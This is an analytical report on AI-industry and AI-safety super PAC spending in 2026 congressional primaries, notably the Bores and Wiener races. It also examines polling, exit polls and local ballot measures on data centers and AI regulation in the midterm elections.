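| Think Big | Oppose Bores | $8.16 million | Transformer |
| Super PAC backed by Bloomberg | Support Lasher | About $10 million | NOTUS |

These groups spent at least $17.9 million supporting Bores, close to Rogelberg's figure of $19 million. The figures for the smaller groups may omit some June spending, which could explain the difference. The best estimate is therefore $18 million to $19 million for Bores and a little over $8 million against him.

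Groups supporting Bores spent more than twice as much as Think Big, so the AI industry did not simply outspend him. But Bloomberg's money also worked against Bores by helping Lasher. Bloomberg's money and Think Big's totaled about $18.2 million, roughly the same as the outside money for Bores.

### What voters in Manhattan chose between

The race was a poor indicator of how Democratic voters felt about AI, although NOTUS wrote that many people saw it as a likely one. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, supported a moratorium on building data centers. Schlossberg had criticized the act as "watered down". A voter who cared only about frontier safety rules could therefore have chosen any of the three leading candidates, and one who wanted to slow the whole industry had good reason to consider Lasher.

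Lasher campaigned mainly on housing, affordability and his experience in Democratic politics. Many of his voters may have liked Bores's work on AI and still preferred Lasher for other reasons. Without a survey asking them why they voted for him, nobody can tell how many cared about AI.

The result rules out some extreme claims. Bores would be unlikely to have won about 35% of the vote in a field of eight if an AI safety record badly damaged a candidate among Democrats. He also should have done better, given $18 million of outside support, if such a record were enough to win a primary. The result is equally consistent with many smaller effects, good or bad.

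The race was also close. Lasher won by 4 points, a margin that would have disappeared if 2 in every 100 voters had switched from him to the runner-up. Nadler's endorsement, Bloomberg's money and Think Big's ads could each have moved that many voters. Any of them may have been necessary for his victory, but we can't tell from the result which were.

The vote also didn't measure what people thought of the industry's case against the RAISE Act. Super PACs don't have to campaign on the issue that motivates their donors, and a voter who turned against Bores over another part of his record would have helped the industry without agreeing with it about AI. The tracker announced on the effective altruism forum was created partly out of frustration that the AI networks kept their policy goals separate from their campaign messages. The DNC resolution on AI and cryptocurrency money contains a similar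 complaint.

### Whether the attacks backfired

After the primary, some of Bores's allies argued that Leading the Future had helped him. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before the network got involved. He said the backlash "elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat".

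The attacks surely made Bores better known. Few state assembly members get national coverage, but he became the country's best-known target of AI money. People who read about the super PAC learned that he had written an AI safety law and that technology investors wanted to stop him. That could make him more appealing to Democrats who distrust those investors.

But the March polls fit poorly with a large backlash among voters. By then Think Big had been advertising for about three months, and two of the three polls still had Bores at 11%. If he started in single digits, as Calvin said, those polls allow for only a small gain from the first $2 million of attacks. Public First Action's poll had him at 20%, which would suggest a larger effect, but that group was trying to elect him.

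Lasher's gains weaken the claim more. Between Leading the Future's March poll and the primary, Bores gained 24 points and Lasher gained 33. Starting from Public First Action's poll, Bores gained 15 and Lasher 20. Lasher gained more in both comparisons, although Think Big was not attacking him. In a crowded primary, many voters decide late, and candidates who start to look like possible winners take support from the others. Bores might have gained a good deal that way without any attack ads.

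Lasher is an imperfect comparison because he had Bloomberg's money and endorsements that Bores lacked. Spending to support Bores also grew from $600,000 to about $18 million after March, which could explain much of his rise. Some of that money probably came in response to the attacks, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. Public First existed to oppose Leading the Future, and it might have spent much less on Bores if Think Big had not attacked him.

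The attacks may therefore have backfired by provoking donors, even if they didn't make voters more sympathetic. Calvin's account doesn't distinguish between these two effects. The difference matters for future candidates, because if the attacks helped mainly by provoking donors, being attacked would help much less without support from a rival network.

Calvin also pointed out that Leading the Future had not celebrated Bores's defeat, and took this as a sign that the network knew it wasn't responsible. This is weak evidence, because the winner supported the same law and celebrating would have drawn attention to how little the network had gained on policy. The campaign may still have worked as a warning to other legislators, whether or not it changed any votes. A state senator considering an AI bill now knows that it could bring $8 million of attack ads and that the best-known target of such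 ads lost.

Think Big sent some of its attacks by post, so it could have tested their effect by leaving out a random group of households and surveying both groups a week later. Higher support for Bores among households that were sent the leaflets would have been good evidence that the leaflets backfired among voters. Without such a test, the claim that they backfired remains possible but unproven.

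### Wiener in San Francisco

Wiener launched his campaign in October 2025, before Nancy Pelosi announced her retirement. He was much better known locally than Bores, after about 15 years in city and state politics, so a San Francisco voter could have had a firm opinion of him without knowing about SB 53. In February 2026 he won the endorsement of the California Democratic Party. An Associated Press profile in Stocktonia (2026) described his work on housing, climate, transgender rights and masks worn by federal agents, and his changed language on the war in Gaza, but didn't mention his AI laws.

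*Scott Wiener's Tech Platform*, from his campaign, goes well beyond that law. It proposes a federal body to oversee AI safety and minimum standards for developers, with independent outsiders checking compliance. If a company repeatedly and willfully broke the standards, a court could halt its development work until it complied. The platform would also tax AI companies and other businesses that make very large profits by using AI. It opposes federal preemption of state laws.

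Wiener's platform combines safety warnings about biological weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure with a populist message that the future of AI "isn't up to the VCs and CEOs". His record gave him some protection against doubts about his sincerity, but his opponents could also attack it.

Saikat Chakrabarti, a wealthy former technology executive and former aide to Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, wanted stricter control of the industry. He proposed a Federal AI Safety Administration that would test models and require companies to get a license before training them, according to Mission Local. He also wanted a publicly owned AI laboratory and a moratorium on data centers. He would use the moratorium as leverage to negotiate regulations with companies. Connie Chan, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, also supported a moratorium. She doubted that AI would change as much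 as people expected, and her priority was to keep it from taking jobs.

In April 2026, Chakrabarti accused Wiener of weakening SB 53 after meeting industry lobbyists and being rewarded with "a huge super PAC." He said Wiener had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and reduced protection for whistleblowers, according to New India Abroad. He also said AI companies spent $1 million every 20 minutes. That is about $26 billion a year, so the comparison fits only the biggest developers, but he was right that the fine is small for a large developer.

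The corruption charge is much harder to support. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's stronger bill a year earlier, so Wiener had an obvious reason to write a weaker one even if no donor asked for it. Chakrabarti showed that Wiener had compromised and that people connected with AI were now helping him, but not that he had compromised in exchange for their help.

Wiener's campaign answered such criticism mainly with his record. His platform describes him as the first American legislator to prove he could "take on Big Tech" and pass sweeping AI rules. In it, he also proposes outside verification, which SB 53 lacks. His spokesman had earlier attacked Chakrabarti over Chakrabarti's personal fortune, saying he had "already spent more on this race than every other candidate combined", as KQED's *Big money pours into San Francisco race to replace Rep. Nancy Pelosi* reported.

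In May, Public First Action, which campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, gave $500,000 to Abundant Future, a super PAC backed by the technology investors Garry Tan and Chris Larsen. Abundant Future had spent $621,000 against Chakrabarti, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Public First Action thus helped pay for attacks on a candidate who wanted stricter AI rules than Wiener did. Gazetteer SF's *A parody Connie Chan chatbot is Scott Wiener’s newest tactic* describes $500,000 from Public First as support for Wiener, and this is probably the same money.

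That makes more sense if Kovacevich is right that Public First Action wants legislators to know it will support those who pass AI laws, because Wiener had passed one and Chakrabarti had never held office. It looks odd if the group was choosing between platforms.

According to Ballotpedia, Pelosi endorsed Chan on May 18, two weeks before the primary. Wiener still finished first. KTVU's *Live 2026 election results* (2026) gave him 41.3%, Chan 28.6% and Chakrabarti 14.9% in an incomplete count. Wiener and Chan, both Democrats, advanced to the November election.

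Chan and Chakrabarti, who both supported a data center moratorium, together had 43.5%, slightly more than Wiener, who didn't support one. This doesn't mean the moratorium narrowly won, because voters had many other reasons to choose between the three. Pelosi's endorsement, for example, probably brought Chan some voters who had never thought about data centers.

After Chakrabarti was out of the race, Chan took up his line of attack on Wiener. In the summer, Wiener's campaign released a chatbot that parodied Chan. Her spokesman, Ian Krager, told 48 Hills (2026), a local outlet hostile to Wiener, that Wiener was "bought and paid for by Big AI", and told Gazetteer SF that he had "cozied up to Big AI and corporate money". Chan had promised not to take money from corporate PACs, so the accusation also helped her contrast herself with Wiener.

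Chan lost the election. In the first November results, with 29% of the votes counted, Wiener led her 57% to 43% (Gilman and Zhou, 2026, *Scott Wiener takes commanding lead over Connie Chan in S.F. congressional race*). She conceded the next day (Zhou and Rivano Barros, 2026, *Scott Wiener wins S.F. congressional race after Connie Chan concedes*). Supporters had spent at least $18 million to back Wiener and $5 million to back Chan. *Scott Wiener’s experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) attributes his victory to the three advantages in its title, which do not include his AI safety record.

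### Why one author won and the other lost

The candidates' positions in their local parties are a more likely explanation for the different results than their laws, since the amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53. Wiener had represented San Francisco for years and had the state party's support. In Manhattan, the retiring congressman, the governor and a former mayor supported Lasher, while Bores had national fame and donors from elsewhere.

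The electorates also differed, because San Francisco's primary was open to voters of every party and New York's was not. Republicans who voted in the San Francisco race in November had to choose between two Democrats. Some may have picked Wiener as the more moderate of the two, and their votes would be weak evidence of Democratic opinion on AI.

Transformer's list of candidates Think Big spent money against includes only Bores, not Wiener. Wiener had been writing AI safety laws for longer, so he would have been the obvious target if Leading the Future's network had wanted to punish everyone who wrote one. But he was also the favorite, while Bores was one of several little-known candidates in an open race and must have looked easier to beat.

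If that is why the network chose Bores, his defeat overstates the danger for other legislators who write AI laws, because a group that attacks only vulnerable candidates will have a good record even if its ads have no effect. Wiener's victory understates the danger, since he never faced $8 million of hostile advertising from the industry. Nobody has yet seen how such a campaign would affect a well-established Democrat with an AI safety record.

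No leading candidate in either race asked Democrats to vote for less regulation. Schlossberg, Chakrabarti and Chan all attacked their opponents by arguing for stricter rules or tighter control of the companies. Candidates generally have a good sense of what their voters want, so this is some evidence that opposing AI regulation would have been unpopular with Democrats in these two cities. It is weaker evidence about Democrats elsewhere, because both districts are wealthy and heavily Democratic, and many people in San Francisco work in technology.

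AI money was awkward even for candidates who favored safety rules. Bores and Wiener could argue that their support came from people who wanted safeguards, but Lasher grouped both AI networks together and Chan's spokesman spoke simply of "Big AI". Voters may not care whether a company wants more rules or fewer. Most of the likely primary voters in the Hart poll wanted the party's nominee to refuse AI companies' money.

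### Super PACs in other 2026 primaries

Elsewhere, candidates backed by AI money usually won. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* reports that they won all five of their primaries on May 19 and all four of their Texas runoffs a week later. The winners included candidates backed by each network.

| Primary or runoff, May 2026 | Winner | Network behind the winner | Network's spending | Result |
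|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky Senate, Republican | Andy Barr | Leading the Future | $676,000 | 64% to 28% |
| Oregon 4th district, Democratic | Val Hoyle | Leading the Future | $292,000 | 78% |
| Pennsylvania 7th district, Democratic | Bob Brooks | Public First | $263,000 | 42% in a field of four |
| Texas 9th district, Republican | Alex Mealer | Public First | $610,000, plus $98,000 against the opponent | 69% to 31% |
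| Texas 19th district, Republican | Tom Sell | Leading the Future | $579,000 | 66% to 34% |
| Texas 33rd district, Democratic | Colin Allred | Public First | $400,000 | 55% to 45% |
| Texas 35th district, Republican | Carlos De La Cruz | Public First | $1.49 million | 58% to 42% |

A network can build a record like this by supporting candidates who would have won anyway. Hoyle was already in Congress, President Trump had endorsed Barr, and Brooks was leading in the polls when Jobs and Democracy PAC began supporting him three days before the vote. Most of these margins were far too large for a few hundred thousand dollars to explain. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that AI super PACs mostly support incumbents, who overwhelmingly win. Rogelberg could therefore write that AI companies were getting "very little in return" even though so many of their candidates were winning.

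In Oklahoma's Republican Senate primary, for example, Defending Our Values had spent $808,000 on Representative Kevin Hern by mid-June, and American Mission had added $221,000. The networks disagree about AI regulation, so they can't both have expected Hern to vote their way on every AI bill. More likely, each wanted to be on good terms with a strong favorite.

Leading the Future attacked Bores but supported other Democrats. Think Big spent more than $1 million each on Representative Ritchie Torres of New York and three former members of Congress, Jesse Jackson Jr., Melissa Bean and Ben McAdams. In Texas, the network had supported only Republicans by mid-March, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported that AI groups also spent money on state elections, mainly in eight states that included California and Texas.

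A Republican race in Utah came closer to providing this test than the Manhattan race did. The White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a state legislator, to drop a bill on AI transparency. He refused, attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the State Senate, and won on the same day that Bores lost. The race was small and he may have won for local reasons, but it shows that a Republican could defy Trump on AI and still win a contest within his own party.

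By July, candidates were "not definitively winning or losing on the AI issue alone", according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Leading the Future still had $31.5 million to spend after sending another $20 million to Think Big and American Mission.

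## How much AI mattered to the vote

Few voters treated AI as a priority in 2025, but in November 2026 more than half told exit pollsters that AI and data centers were a major factor in their vote. In polls shortly before the election, only about 3% had called data centers the most important issue. Both results can be true because an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the most important one. Most of the growing opposition was to data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models, and the main reasons opponents gave had little to do with safety rules for the most advanced models.

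### How the question changes the answer

Salience, the weight voters give an issue compared with others, can look higher or lower depending on how pollsters ask about it. Voters are least likely to name an issue when asked an open question about the country's most important problem. When they choose from a list, the result depends on what else is on it and whether they can choose more than one issue. They are most likely to name an issue as important when asked whether it was a factor in their vote, since they can say yes to every issue the pollster brings up.

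Small changes in a question's wording can also change the answers a great deal. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes an experiment in which the survey firm TrueDot.ai polled 1,952 registered voters on October 29, 2026, and split them at random into two halves. TrueDot asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced them. With nearly 1,000 people in each half, chance could easily produce a difference of 4 points, but not one of 24.

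Asking "how much" implies some influence, so people who had barely thought about data centers may have answered "some" to be agreeable. OpenAI paid for the survey and probably preferred low figures, but that can't explain why two random halves of the same sample differed. When TrueDot asked for the single most important issue, 3% chose data centers, which ranked 14th out of 15. The survey therefore gave figures of 3%, 33% and 57% for the same issue, depending on the question.

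### How data centers became an issue

In December 2025, 7% of Americans surveyed by the polling project Navigator chose AI as a priority for the president and Congress. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau 2026) reports that the figure had risen to 16% by September 2026. In the September poll, 60% chose the cost of living, 44% jobs and the economy, and 38% health care. People could evidently choose several priorities, since those three figures add up to 142%, but most did not choose AI.

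Data centers had already come up in the November 2025 state elections. Fortune (2025) suggested that the issue had resonated with voters but noted that no exit polls yet showed whether they had been thinking about it.

Opposition to data centers then grew quickly. Navigator found that the share of Americans who opposed one in their local community rose from 32% in December 2025 to 58% in September 2026, and strong opposition rose from 17% to 36%. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's polling shows a similar trend. In its spring survey, 49% opposed new data centers in their area and 21% supported them, according to the Miami Herald's *The government hasn't done enough to regulate AI*. PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* reported that opposition had reached 61% by summer.

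Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst asked 1,000 adults about data centers in August 2026 and published the results by party in *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026). In their poll and two others, majorities of both parties opposed a data center in their own community.

| Poll, 2026 | Democrats opposed | Independents opposed | Republicans opposed | Partisan gap | Source |
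|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMass, August | 76% | 67% | 52% | 24 points | The Conversation |
| Navigator, September | 63% | 56% | 53% | 10 points | Boudreau |
| CBS News exit poll, November | 87% | 78% | 62% | 25 points | Lundry |

Navigator's much smaller gap may come from its wording or its sample. The other two gaps are about as wide as the autumn gap on whether AI was moving too fast, and far wider than the June 2026 gap on testing powerful models before release, where the parties hardly differed. Data centers are unpopular in both parties, but they divide Democrats from Republicans more than frontier safety rules do.

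Concern about the environment probably explains part of that division. In an AP-NORC poll, the share of Americans who were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact rose from 41% in 2025 to 53% in 2026. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, according to *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, 2026).

President Trump may be another cause. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports on a Politico poll in which opinions of data centers shifted when the projects were linked to him. In August, Trump wrote that communities should reject data centers only if they wanted to end up "backwards and poor".

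### What the exit polls measured

In the NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial (23%) or major (33%) factor in their vote for Congress. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that more than half of voters considered AI data centers a major factor. In the AP Voter Poll, about one in four called them "crucial".

In an NBC poll before the election, just 3% called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country, Reason reported. That matches the 3% in TrueDot's survey.

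The exit poll let voters rate more than one issue as important. In NBC's results, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran, 73% immigration enforcement, and 56% AI and data centers. On average, voters gave nearly four of these five issues that rating. A voter who ranked data centers fourth, behind prices, corruption and Iran, would be among the 56% in the exit poll but not the 3% in the earlier poll.

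| What people answered | Poll | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a priority for the president and Congress, with several choices allowed | Navigator, December 2025 | 7% | Boudreau |
| The same | Navigator, September 2026 | 16% | Boudreau |
| AI data centers are the country's most important issue | NBC News, October 2026 | 3% | Reason |
| Data centers are the most important issue in my vote | TrueDot, October 2026 | 3% | Lundry |
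| Candidates' positions on data centers influenced my vote, after a yes-or-no question | TrueDot, October 2026 | 33% | Lundry |
| They influenced it "a lot" or "some", with no yes-or-no question first | TrueDot, October 2026 | 57% | Lundry |
| AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor | NBC News exit poll, November 2026 | 56% | Lundry |

NBC's 56% is probably too high as a measure of influence. If NBC had first asked whether the issue mattered at all, and the answers had fallen in the same proportion as TrueDot's, the figure would have been about 32%. Calling an issue a major factor also doesn't mean it changed someone's vote. A person who has voted Democratic for 30 years can sincerely call data centers crucial even if they would have voted the same way without the issue.

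The 3% may be too low because the issue overlaps with the cost of living. Reason pointed out that voters mainly worry that data centers will raise electricity prices. A voter who blames a nearby data center for higher bills but names the cost of living as the top issue isn't counted in the 3%, even though data centers influenced them. Climate Power, a climate advocacy group, cited a post-election Hart Research survey in which voters blamed data centers for rising energy prices more than any other cause, including oil and gas companies and Trump (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

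These salience figures are for all voters. Democrats were the most opposed to local data centers, but that doesn't show how many of them considered the issue crucial.

### The local ballot measures

On election day, voters in ten states also decided local measures on data centers. Ballotpedia's count, which The Conversation cites, shows voters favoring limits in 40 of 41 cases, while Lundry's shows 46 of 47. The totals probably differ because the two lists have different inclusion rules. For example, Wilmington, Ohio, held four separate votes on rezoning land for data centers, and Ballotpedia's list includes a Kansas measure on battery storage. Reason reported the day after the election that the side favoring limits had lost two of the 41.

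Most of the results weren't close. Across all 47 measures in Lundry's list, about 73% of some 260,000 votes favored restrictions. In Wilmington, about 80% voted to overturn the rezonings, although the developer's deal had reportedly already collapsed.

| Type of measure | Number | Average share for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
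| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| Planning rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, set conditions for large data centers seeking tax breaks and passed with 87%. Voters were much less supportive of procedures than of bans. The only defeat was in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of 430 voters rejected a requirement for an independent review and public hearing before approval of large industrial projects. Frontier safety rules are also mostly procedures, so this result is weak evidence that opponents of data centers may not support them. But Harwood is tiny, and its measure didn't mention AI.

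The towns weren't a random sample of the country, because a measure usually reaches the ballot where people are already upset. Still, the 73% is close to the result of the NBC exit poll, where 76% of voters nationally opposed a data center in their community. People seem to have voted much as they told pollsters they would.

The ballot measures don't show how much voters cared. A vote from someone who mildly disliked the idea of a data center counted the same as a vote from someone who had spent months fighting one. A measure on a single subject also doesn't require voters to weigh that subject against others, as they must when they choose a member of Congress.

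### Whether AI won votes for Democrats

Democrats campaigned as if the issue would help them. By the end of October, campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on general election ads about data centers, $140 million of it by Democrats, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026). The figures came from the tracking firm AdImpact, which found no ad making an openly positive case for data centers. More than half the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania.

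Climate Power later cited an AdImpact total of $311 million for ads mentioning AI data centers. Campaigns are unlikely to have spent another $138 million in the last few days, so the higher figure probably covers a longer period or includes ads that mentioned data centers only in passing.

Campaigns also attacked technology companies more broadly. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted what it calls "tech accountability" messages in 136 races for Congress or governor, from 125 Democratic campaigns and 28 Republican ones. The group argues that because campaigns test messages before spending heavily on them, the wide use of these messages is strong evidence that they work. That is a fair point, but campaigns also copy each other, and attacks on technology companies over data centers had ranked near the bottom in Blue Rose Research's tests. *Reason* noted that campaign operatives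 in both parties told the *New York Post* just before the election that ads against data centers were doing poorly.

Few of these ads seem to have been about frontier safety rules. The ads most often linked big technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington. Tech Oversight also found some candidates warning of AI's dangers. It may have missed others, because its listed search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "kids online" but not "AI safety".

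Several Democrats who campaigned against data centers won difficult races. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Senator Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and beat him by about five points. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa promised to halt new data center approvals and defeated Governor Greg Abbott. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) noted that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers also ended long Republican holds on the governorships in Ohio and Georgia.

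Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) tries to show the pattern across Congress with a scorecard that rates members from AI skeptic to AI booster. It reports that "two of the five" defeated Republican senators, "or 60 percent", had booster scores, but two out of five is 40%. Newsweek may have counted a third senator, Darline Graham of South Carolina, whom the article mentions for the AI money spent on her campaign, not for her score. The House percentage is correct, since 13 boosters among 15 defeated Republicans is 87%.

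More importantly, Newsweek does not compare the losers with the Republicans who kept their seats. If 80% of all House Republicans were boosters and being one made no difference, about 12 of any 15 losers would be boosters, so 13 would be unremarkable. Newsweek also published the day after the election, when some races still had uncounted votes.

Democrats gained nearly everywhere, so most of their messages will look effective and any single cause is hard to isolate. *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026) reports that by November 6 the party had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats, its biggest congressional landslide in half a century.

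Voters had many reasons other than AI to turn against Republicans. In the *National Pre-election Study* (2026), a survey of 3,915 likely voters in the last week of October, 60% disapproved of Trump's performance, 46% called the economy poor, and Democrats led the House vote by 53% to 44%. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) described the party's voters as united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most.

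Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, which CBS News reported as evidence that the opposition benefited the party. But most opponents would have voted for Democrats even if data centers had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats are more likely to oppose them. If 87% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans oppose a local data center, and the two groups are equally large, Democrats will make up 58% of the opponents.

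The most direct evidence against the claim is an analysis by Dave Vorland, who compared advertising data with the election results. Reason reported his finding that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't. The magazine suggested that candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. That fits Texas, where Abbott had also called for restrictions, and Ohio, where Husted had sponsored legislation to stop data centers from raising household bills, though both men still lost.

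Vorland's finding may also reflect where the ads ran. Campaigns advertise most in close races, and Democrats usually win by less in swing states than in safe seats, whatever the ads are about. A fair comparison would measure each candidate against how Democrats normally do in the same place. Reason gives no figures from the analysis and doesn't mention such an adjustment, so the finding is weak evidence that the ads did harm, though it does count against the idea that they were unusually effective.

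One small campaign dealt with AI regulation itself. In the last week before the election, Tomorrow Together, the Democratic group that supports more AI regulation, spent $4 million in four House districts on ads attacking Republicans for voting in 2025 for the budget bill that would have blocked state AI laws (Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*). At least two of the four Republicans, Rob Bresnahan of Pennsylvania and Derrick Van Orden of Wisconsin, lost. Curi called the campaign a key test of AI's influence on voters, but the group chose competitive districts in a year when Republicans lost many such seats. Showing the ads in randomly chosen parts of each district would have been a much better test.

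The salience figures give a rough idea of how much data centers could have affected the vote. If all the 3% who named data centers as their top issue had switched from Republicans to Democrats, the gap between the parties would have moved by 6 points. Many of them must already have been Democrats, so the effect within that group was surely much smaller. But less committed voters could have switched too. If one in 20 of the 33% who told TrueDot that data centers had influenced them switched, the gap would move by about 3 points. That could decide a close race but would explain only part of a 9-point national lead. Brown's margin of about five points in Ohio would have disappeared if 2.5% of voters had switched, so data centers could have decided that race, though nothing proves that they did.

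Data centers probably helped some Democrats a little, mostly by giving them a local example of high prices and political favors for rich companies. There is no good evidence that AI caused the landslide.

### Which party voters trusted on AI

Polls disagree about whether Democrats had gained issue ownership of AI, as Rob Flaherty of Tomorrow Together claimed after the election.

| Poll, 2026 | People surveyed | Trust Democrats more | Trust Republicans more | Chose neither party | Source |
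|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Adults | 23% | 21% | 39% said neither could do a good job | Labow |
| Quinnipiac, published September 29 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 13% volunteered that there was no difference, and 16% gave no opinion | Quinnipiac |

Quinnipiac and AP-NORC polled at almost the same time but found Democratic leads of 13 and 2 points. The most likely reason is how they treated people who trust neither party. AP-NORC counted "neither" as a regular answer, and it was the most common one. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) shows that Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when respondents volunteered it, which encouraged people with a slight preference to name a party.

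Democrats seem to have gained more from that encouragement, perhaps because many of their voters were unhappy with them. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 43% of Democrats disapproved of their own party's members of Congress, compared with 28% of Republicans. A dissatisfied Democrat could choose "neither" in the AP-NORC poll and still name the Democrats in Quinnipiac's. AP-NORC also surveyed all adults, including people who follow politics too little to have registered to vote.

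Other polls don't settle which party has the advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports surveyed 1,074 likely voters in mid-September and reported a "significant advantage" for Democrats (*Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*), but only subscribers can see the party figures. A New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a slight edge, though a lead that small can be hard to tell from a tie.

Annenberg's spring survey compared Trump with Kamala Harris, the Democrat he defeated in 2024, so it measured opinions of two politicians more than of their parties. Democrats and Republicans disagreed about whether Harris would have done better on several other issues. They were closer on AI, and 22% of each party thought she would have done "about the same" as Trump. The survey also came months before Trump refused calls to slow AI development. His refusal could explain why later polls were better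 for Democrats, but not why AP-NORC still found a near tie in late September.

Democrats' biggest reported advantage is on data centers, where Hart Research found them 21 points ahead among battleground voters at the election, according to Climate Power's memo. Neither party had led in August. Tomorrow Together's own polls in its four target districts showed Democrats leading by 7 to 10 points on holding AI executives accountable. Both sponsors wanted Democrats to campaign on these subjects. They also asked about topics on which Trump's friendliness toward the industry was a particular weakness, whereas "handling AI" could mean anything from medical research to competition with China.

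Democrats' 13-point lead on AI in the Quinnipiac poll may reflect their general popularity rather than a belief that they were especially good on AI. In the same poll, voters preferred a Democratic House by 51% to 39%, and Democrats led on all seven issues tested, by an average of about 11 points. More people declined to pick a party on AI than on any other issue. The Democratic lead on AI could shrink quickly if the party became less popular or Republicans changed their position.

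### Whether voters were asking for safety rules

Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the FRONTIER Act, read the election as a vote for AI regulation. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) drew on the local ballot measures and exit polls and called it "obvious that candidates who promised rules on AI won". She used the result to argue for a stronger version of her bill, which would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and let the government pause a model that posed a catastrophic risk.

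Local voters were deciding on zoning, construction and tax breaks in their own towns, not on what AI developers had to test or report. If a town banned every data center, a developer could still train the same model in another county, and the developer's testing and reporting requirements would not change.

Opponents' reasons for objecting to data centers are also mostly local or economic. In TrueDot's survey, 23% named higher electricity bills as their worry about data centers, while 15% named harm from AI, 15% strain on the electric grid and 13% water use. Navigator found that 44% were concerned about energy use and utility costs and 38% about water. When the UMass researchers asked people to explain their views in their own words, 28% mentioned the environment and 15% their quality of life. *The Midterms’ Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) cites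 a Gallup poll in which 72% gave environmental or quality-of-life reasons.

Of these results, TrueDot's 15% for harm from AI comes closest to measuring concern about frontier safety, but some of those respondents may have been thinking of lost jobs or fake videos rather than biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

*Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that support for statewide moratoriums on data centers also softened if AI companies agreed to pay the electricity costs and reduce the environmental damage. People who opposed data centers because they feared what the AI models inside could do would have no reason to change their minds over these concessions.

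Voters also object more to data centers closer to home. A Stockton University poll found New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers in the country as a whole, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. A dangerous AI model would pose the same risk wherever a company trained it, so at least 25 points of the local opposition must have come from other concerns.

Some voters want AI development to continue but don't want a data center nearby. In a CNBC poll, nearly 55% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% favored a pause. Yet 40% of them opposed a data center within ten miles of home, and 29% supported one (Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026)). Among Democrats, 80% opposed a nearby data center and 4% supported one, so many more of them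 could have objected both to the local project and to AI development more broadly.

The exit polls support Trahan slightly better than the ballot measures do. NBC asked about "AI and data centers" together, so some of the 56% may have been thinking about AI itself, though the results don't show how many. In Tomorrow Together's polls, voters in the four districts were more concerned about attempts to block state AI laws than about disputes over data centers. That would help her case if it held more widely, but the polls covered only swing districts and came from a group preparing ads on that subject.

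Anger about data centers and support for AI regulation may also both come from a feeling that the public has no say. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited data centers. Navigator found that 24% were concerned about secrecy and residents' lack of a say. Someone who thinks a company shouldn't decide alone where to build may also think it shouldn't decide alone whether its model is safe, but none of these polls connected the two opinions.

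Trahan's claim that voters want rules for AI has stronger support. Quinnipiac found in September that 71% preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, and most Democrats supported safety testing even after hearing arguments against it. Those polls asked about regulation directly, unlike the ballot measures.
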